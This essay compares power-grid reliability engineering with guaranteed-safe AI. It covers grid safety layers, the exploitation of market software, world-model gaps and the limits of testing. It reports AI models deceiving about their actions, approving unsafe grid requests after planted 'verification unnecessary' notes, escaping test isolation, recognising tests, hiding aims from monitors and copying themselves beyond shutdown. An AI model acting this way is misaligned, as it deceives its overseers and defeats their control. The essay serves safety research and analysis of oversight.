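Load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed but could not stop the cascade, according to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* attributes this to excess voltage, which disconnecting customers raised further.

The blackout did not meet the other two conditions either. A monitor that measured only the transmission voltage would have raised no alarm while the first plants were disconnecting. After the transformer near Granada tripped, a backup would have had only 22 seconds to act before Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronization with the rest of the European grid. Parts of Spain had no power for up to 16 hours.

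Load shedding thus protects against almost any cause of a power shortage but not against other kinds of failure. Engineers can add backups for high voltage and other dangers, but somebody has to think of each danger first. A list of backups can therefore have gaps, just like a list of contingencies, although each backup covers many more causes than one contingency does.

### Safety layers for AI on simulated grids

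In 2026 several researchers tested safety layers that check an AI system's proposed actions before they reach a simulated grid. These layers resemble the decision module more than a runtime monitor, since they mostly assume the model is correct.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) examines what would happen if an attacker misled a language model that was helping to run a power grid. Its safety layer simulates each proposed action and blocks any that would overload a line, split the grid, exceed a generator's limits or cut off too much demand. Rafy tested it on a standard 14-node grid, using a random program instead of a real language model to make the proposals. In the attack test, 421 of the 500 proposals were unsafe. The safety layer blocked all 421, while a filter that looked for suspicious wording let 210 through.

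But Rafy judged the proposals with the same model that the safety layer used and acknowledges that the perfect score therefore shows only that the software applied its own rules correctly. In a second test, the simulated grid differed from the layer's model. The layer approved 5.6% of the unsafe actions when real demand at each node differed from the reading by up to 20%, and 30% when every line could carry 20% less than the model assumed. Even a 5% error in the line limits led it to approve 10%. The model also left out voltage limits and reactive power, so the layer could not have detected the problem in Spain.

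*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a controller trained by trial and error in Grid2Op, a grid simulator. A safety layer used the simulator's own model to check each action one step ahead. After a forced line outage on a small grid, the controller alone lasted about 50 of 200 steps on average. With the safety layer it lasted 158, but the peak load on the lines still averaged 14% over the limit. According to the appendix, the layer replaces a rejected action with no action, which is a poor backup if the outage has already overloaded a line. A different controller, which chose from a few simple actions, lasted all 200 steps with the safety layer.

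On a much larger grid, the original controller lasted all 200 steps without the safety layer, so that test can't show the layer prevented a collapse. The preprint also contains placeholder text and describes the backup in two different ways, so its figures need confirmation.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, ran a harder test by separating the simulated true grid, a local network with 123 nodes and 26 solar installations, from the operator's model of it. Operators received requests to let some installations export more power, which would raise the voltage close to the legal limit or just above it. In some tests, an attacker falsified the installations' readings so that they still fitted the operator's model. In others, the records assigned an installation to the wrong phase (one of the three circuits that make up the supply).

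| Safety layer | Unsafe requests approved, false readings | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase | Safe requests rejected, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the same evidence as the AI system | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Same evidence, with a 1% voltage margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Also checks independent smart meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Smart meters and a small trial step | 3% | 12% | 22% |

Independent evidence helped most against the attacker. The 1% margin also helped, but it blocked every safe request because all of them were within 1% of the limit. How the layer used the evidence also mattered. Xia fed the same smart-meter readings into the state estimator and adjusted both methods to reject similar numbers of safe requests. The estimator-based check approved 32% of the unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check, because the estimator averaged the good readings with the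 false ones. When attackers adapted to the direct check, they got 20% of the unsafe requests past it.

The smart meters were less useful when the phase was wrong, because the records gave the meters the wrong phase too. The trial step helped here, in which the operator carries out part of the request and compares the change in voltage with the prediction. This can reveal an error that no ordinary reading would show. But on-demand smart-meter readings take minutes, so the check suits planned changes but not a fast cascade.

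Xia also let three Claude language models decide on such requests. They could read the smart meters and usually did. With no safety layer, they caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests with false readings. But when the data included a note that verification was unnecessary, two of the three approved unsafe requests. A compulsory safety layer prevented the resulting violations. In a later experiment, two of the models could call the safety layer themselves and almost always did, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. The layer had wrongly approved nearly all the remaining violations.

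### Does monitoring concede the point?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI researcher who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but objects that it would be pointless if its advocates believed they had a guarantee. A proof that rules out harm should leave nothing to monitor, so advocates who include a monitor in their plan seem to admit that the proof isn't enough.

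Advocates can answer that the guarantee holds only under a condition, and that the monitor checks whether the condition is met. For example, a proof might show that a train will stop in time if its brakes are good enough. The operator can then measure the brakes to find out whether the proof applies that day. Ammann accepts that the model may be wrong and presents the monitor as an additional layer of defence.

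This answers the charge of inconsistency, but Hatfield-Dodds is right that the certified figure can't fully measure safety. The risk also depends on how often the monitor misses a departure from the model and how often the backup fails, and a proof within the main model can't establish either rate. Ammann's proposed certificate for the controller, monitor and backup together would cover more, but it would still depend on assumptions about which departures can occur.

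Combining a monitor with a backup is most valuable when both rely on weaker assumptions than the main model does. Load shedding assumes little more than that frequency drops when generation falls short of demand, so it can work even when the grid model is badly wrong. A safety layer that uses the same readings and model as the AI system will usually be wrong when the AI system is.

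## Whether the grid record carries over to advanced AI

The grid record applies to advanced AI only as far as the two are alike. They differ in how well people can recover from a failure, how much people can learn from it, whether anything is searching for errors in the model behind the guarantee, and how much of the world that model has to cover.

### Recovery

Engineers can restart a grid after a total blackout. Most power stations need outside electricity to run their own pumps and controls, but a few, often hydroelectric ones, can start without it. Each of these energises a nearby line, supplies some customers, and then powers up the next station. Operators add demand in small steps because a large step could make the frequency collapse again. Once the restored areas are steady, operators connect them. In April 2025, Spain also drew power from France and Morocco to speed up the process.

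Still, some of the harm is permanent. Winter Storm Uri, which caused the Texas blackouts of 2021, killed more than 700 people, according to estimates. Wood Mackenzie links many of these deaths to the loss of power, which led to hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning from portable generators. But Texas got its electricity back and could change its rules.

Some AI catastrophes might not allow a second attempt. If an AI system copied itself onto computers around the world, people might be unable to switch it off. And if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it.

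The acceptable failure rate is much lower when a failure is irreversible. A country could tolerate one total blackout every 50 years on average, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, an irreversible catastrophe would have an 87% chance of happening within a century. Keeping the risk below 1% per century would require an annual chance of about 1 in 10,000, which is 200 times lower than the blackout rate. A grid can have an excellent record by ordinary standards without showing that anyone can keep the risk that low.

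Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI can answer that irreversible dangers are a problem for every safety method, especially for methods that correct faults only after they appear. They can also make recovery part of the safety specification by requiring the AI system to stay in conditions from which people or a backup controller can still take over. But this requirement depends on the world model to predict whether recovery is possible, and a model that underestimates what an AI system could do to its operators will overestimate their ability to stop it.

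The grid record applies almost directly to uses like the city's battery, which don't raise this problem because the worst they can cause is a blackout.

### Learning from failures

Grids are also reliable because people change the rules after blackouts. Before the 2003 blackout, American reliability standards were largely voluntary. Congress made them enforceable in 2005, and since 2007 utilities have faced fines for breaking them. One standard requires owners of major transmission lines to keep trees a minimum distance from the lines.

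Protection against cold took longer. Rich Glick, who chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in 2021, said the recommendations made after the Texas freeze of 2011 "were not acted on", according to Daily Energy Insider's *FERC, NERC call for greater industry preparedness to prevent winter outages*. Regulators made winter protection compulsory only after Uri.

The new standards require the owner of a power plant to calculate an extreme cold temperature for its site and prepare the plant to run at that temperature. Hourly readings from December to February have fallen below it only 0.2% of the time since 2000, or about four hours in an average winter. The reform thus contains a small model of the weather, and a plant that meets the standard may still freeze in a storm worse than any since 2000. NERC (2025) also saw a need to review the accuracy of these calculations in parts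 of the South.

POWER's *Five Winters After Uri* gives figures for the first three events below. The figures cover different regions, so the amounts of lost generation are only roughly comparable.

| Event | Generation lost (MW) | Customers' demand cut off deliberately (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 61,305 | 23,418 |
| Elliott, December 2022 | 90,500 | 5,400 |
| Arctic storms, January 2025 | 71,022 | None |
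| Fern and Gianna, January to February 2026 | Similar to January 2025 | None |

The last two rows are encouraging. FERC, in its review of the 2026 storms, credits the new standards, better preparation and the recommendations of its own earlier reports. Howland adds in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (2026) that transfers of power between regions helped. Texas, which had suffered most in 2021, got through Fern without declaring an emergency or asking customers to save electricity, according to grid operator ERCOT's own account, *Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

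But other things also helped the grid get through Fern, which the head of NERC described to Congress as a near miss (Robb 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*). Grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the highest level, and the federal government issued 20 emergency orders to make more power available. The storm was also milder than first forecast, and demand fell because many schools and businesses closed.

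Some evidence also suggests that the plants themselves have not improved much. NERC found that their performance in the winter of 2024–25 was consistent with earlier years. Goggin (2026) testified to the House of Representatives that failures at gas plants were the main cause of trouble in every recent period of extreme cold. They made up 55% of unplanned outages and reductions in output during Uri and 63% during Elliott. A better test would compare how many plants failed at the same temperature before and after the reforms. For now, the record shows two difficult winters without deliberate blackouts, and it's hard to say how much of that is due to the reforms.

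### How airliners became reliable

This kind of learning is central to *Rational Accidents*, the sociologist John Downer's 2024 book on technologies that must almost never fail. Airliners come close to the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, although no test could have shown in advance that they would. Downer argues that they became this reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly. Airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft for tens of millions of hours a year, and investigators study each accident. Since the next aircraft resembles the last, most of what investigators learn still applies to it.

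One of Downer's examples is an edge failure. In 1988 part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. Engineers had expected any tear in the metal skin to open a small flap and release the cabin pressure safely, but on this old aircraft many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up. Regulators then required closer inspection of ageing aircraft. Downer doesn't think the engineers were careless, because they had good reasons for their mistaken assumption. He doubts that nuclear power can claim the same sort of reliability as aviation, since there are far fewer reactors, their designs vary more, and society can't tolerate many accidents to learn from.

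Advanced AI lacks stable designs. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release because the new model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment (how well a system does what people intend). According to reporting quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was more deceptive about which actions it had taken. So experience with one version may not apply even to the next.

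AI has one advantage over aircraft in that experience accumulates quickly. If a million copies of a model work around the clock for 60 days without causing a catastrophe, they accumulate 1.44 billion hours, so by the 3/n rule the rate is below about 2 per billion hours, close to the aviation target. But with a million copies running, a rate just below that bound would still mean about three catastrophes in the next 60 days. The copies also share the same flaws, so they are not a million independent trials.

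If even one catastrophe is unacceptable, people have to learn from failures that do less harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

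Engineers can also correct an explicit world model from its prediction errors, even when nobody gets hurt, as with the city's line failures. Model-based assurance therefore depends less on accidents than aviation did, though engineers may learn little about the largest failures from small errors if harm has a power-law tail.

### Searching for gaps in the model

A storm is no more likely to bring down two power lines together if the operator has left that pair off its list of failures to plan for. But an AI system that searches for good plans may find gaps in a model without intending to cheat. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically.

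Suppose every plan an AI system can find would put 410 MW on a line with a limit of 400 MW. The model's error varies from plan to plan, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 MW. A plan passes the check if the model underestimates the flow by at least 10 MW, which happens about 2.3% of the time. If the system keeps proposing plans until one passes, the chance that an unsafe plan gets through depends on how many it tries. A cautious engineer might lower the limit in the specification to 390 MW.

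| Plans tried | Unsafe plan passes, limit 400 MW | Unsafe plan passes, limit 390 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | Almost certain | 96% |

A margin of 10 MW is ample against errors that occur by chance, but a long enough search will get past it.

The grid record includes an example from electricity trading. California opened a wholesale market in 1998 with scheduling software that simplified the grid into a few large zones. In May 1999, Enron traders scheduled 2,900 MW over a line that could carry 15 MW, and the software accepted the schedule.

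During the California electricity crisis of 2000–01, Enron profited from the difference between the software and the grid. The market paid traders to schedule power against the main flow on a crowded line, because this normally relieves the line. Enron scheduled power in that direction, then scheduled the same amount back to its starting point over lines outside the California operator's area. No net power moved, so no line was relieved, but Enron was still paid because the software covered only the California half of the loop. Drought, expensive gas and a shortage of power stations also contributed to the state's rolling blackouts in 2001.

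In 2009 California replaced the zones with a much more detailed model of the grid. Traders at the bank JPMorgan then exploited other weaknesses, in the rules for paying power plants. Suppose a plant costs $40 per megawatt-hour to run and the market price is $30, so it should stay off. The software uses a plant's bid as a measure of its running cost, so the owner can get the plant switched on by bidding below zero. If the rules also top up the plant's income to cover registered costs of up to $80, the owner makes a profit of $40 per megawatt-hour.

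JPMorgan agreed in 2013 to pay $410m to settle FERC's case, which covered 12 bidding strategies in California and the Midwest. The bank admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

These cases are imperfect evidence about guaranteed-safe AI. The traders exploited rules about money, control rooms ran separate checks on physical safety, and nobody had proved the market software sound. Still, traders with a reason to look found a serious gap in the first model within about a year, and a better model did not stop others from finding new ones. An AI system could search for such gaps much faster, and it might leave less evidence than a bank does.

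Defenders reasonably reply that a guarantee based on a sound model holds however many plans an optimiser searches. If the model's error can never exceed 15 MW, the verifier can add 15 MW to every prediction. A plan that would put 410 MW on the line then always shows at least 410 MW and never passes, even after a billion attempts. A worst-case proof therefore protects better against an optimiser than a low average error does. But the 15 MW bound has to hold for every plan the AI system could propose, including strange ones that no engineer has measured, and an optimiser is more likely than the weather to reach those.

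In her response to critics, Ammann also suggests limiting how much the AI system can choose by requiring a proof that its plan is the only one that meets the requirements. The system can then either give that plan or decline, so it has at most one bit of influence (one yes-or-no choice). If the operator accepted any of 1,024 plans, the system would have ten bits, enough to hide a short message or pick the plan that best suits a hidden aim. A less strict version would cap the number of bits. Grid problems often have many acceptable solutions, so engineers would need extra rules to single one out, and those rules could also have gaps.

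### Closed domains and open ones

A power grid is a bounded system whose physics engineers understand. Hatfield-Dodds accuses advocates of guaranteed-safe AI of using such domains to argue that the method is feasible, then using the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He concedes that these arguments often come from different people. But anyone who uses the grid record to justify guarantees for advanced AI in general has to show that a method feasible in bounded domains is also feasible for general AI.

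In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he adds that a verifier doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather ask directly which threats are worrying and why they would or wouldn't be a problem. He supports verified software as one of several safety measures.

Ammann accepts much of this. She recommends the method for domains that people understand scientifically and where chaotic effects don't dominate, such as grids and supply chains. She does not claim that it can make a chatbot safe or solve every risk from AI. The method would apply to AI systems capable enough to be dangerous to use directly, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles. Each application would be narrow, but engineers could build many of them with the same tools. Secure software and infrastructure would also make it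 harder for any rogue AI system to do damage.

The two sides disagree widely about machines that make DNA to order. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed that such a machine should need a proof that its output is safe before making it. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what all of human DNA does. Ammann argues that to show a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. Nobody would have to predict the course of an illness. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, which she accepts as a drawback of using a cautious model.

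Her approach makes the question much narrower, but it relies on a complete list of the ways into a cell and on accurate predictions of how proteins interact. Even a domain that is closed in theory can contain parts that nobody has recorded. In Spain, for example, engineers understood the physics of voltage, but the studies left out relays inside power plants.

Applying the method only to narrow uses also leaves other AI systems without guarantees. One critic asked Ammann what share of economically valuable work the method could cover. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that companies would give up general systems for narrow ones built this way, because explicit software often performs worse than machine learning. He also thinks a system that only gives advice won't stay limited to advice, since a user can ask it for the best action as a list of commands, send them to a robot, and repeat.

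ARIA is betting that AI will widen the range of systems people can model. Ammann's revised thesis for the programme cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program, work that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If AI agents can write mathematical models and proofs as quickly, small teams could cover systems that now take too much work to formalise. Ammann leaves open how much help people can safely accept from these agents, and whether the leading models will remain reasonably easy to steer through 2030.

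AI could plausibly write the models and find the proofs, since it has improved quickly at both. The case is weaker for gathering the facts that go into the models. An AI agent can write equations for 10,000 relays overnight, but someone has to find out how each relay is set. People also have to review the assumptions. If a model contains 100,000 assumptions and each takes five minutes to review, the work takes more than 8,000 hours, or about four years for one person working full time. Ammann wants AI to help reviewers find hidden assumptions and awkward cases, which could shorten the review if the AI is reliable enough.

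### What testing and alignment training assume

Rejecting guaranteed-safe AI because its assumptions may be false would be unfair without also examining the assumptions behind the alternatives. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real computer systems because the isolation assumed by the tests was missing. These failures also came from a false assumption, although the tests involved no formal proof.

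| Method | What it assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Proof within a world model | The model is sound | Real conditions leave the range it covers |
| Testing | Behaviour in tests resembles behaviour in use | The AI system recognises a test, or the test omits an important situation |
| Alignment training | Training rewards the intended behaviour, which carries over to new situations | The system learns tricks that earn rewards |
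| Containment | The system has no way out | Someone configures the network wrongly |
| Monitoring | Reasoning and actions reveal trouble in time | The system leaves its real aim out of its written reasoning |

Tests can also work well. Before the public used GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI learned from tests that the model had become more deceptive. Alignment training can influence behaviour in situations that nobody has managed to describe mathematically, such as a conversation with a distressed person, where proofs are currently no use.

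Companies are starting to write down the assumptions behind these methods. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, which may or may not include proofs.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies prepare a safety case before training a frontier model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review the safety case and that any of them could veto the training. The managers in charge would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. Training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert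 in time.

The argument would have to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, track whether models know they are being tested, attack their own isolation systems to find weaknesses, and keep records that nobody can alter. The proposal doesn't cover what happens after training, when people use the model. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Thezvi wasn't sure the plan would be enough, but thought carrying it out fully would be a huge improvement on current practice.

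OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and was training its frontier models without live internet access. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. Outside checks remain useful because two independent research groups found several new vulnerabilities in October, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

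OpenAI's leaders later proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open how to enforce the thresholds. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

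Formal proof could strengthen the containment part of such a case. One of OpenAI's incidents began with a misconfiguration that gave a model limited internet access. Tools like those cloud companies use to verify their networks could show that the training system has no permitted connection to the internet. Checking that proof's assumptions about hardware and settings would be far easier than modeling everything an AI system might do once it is outside.
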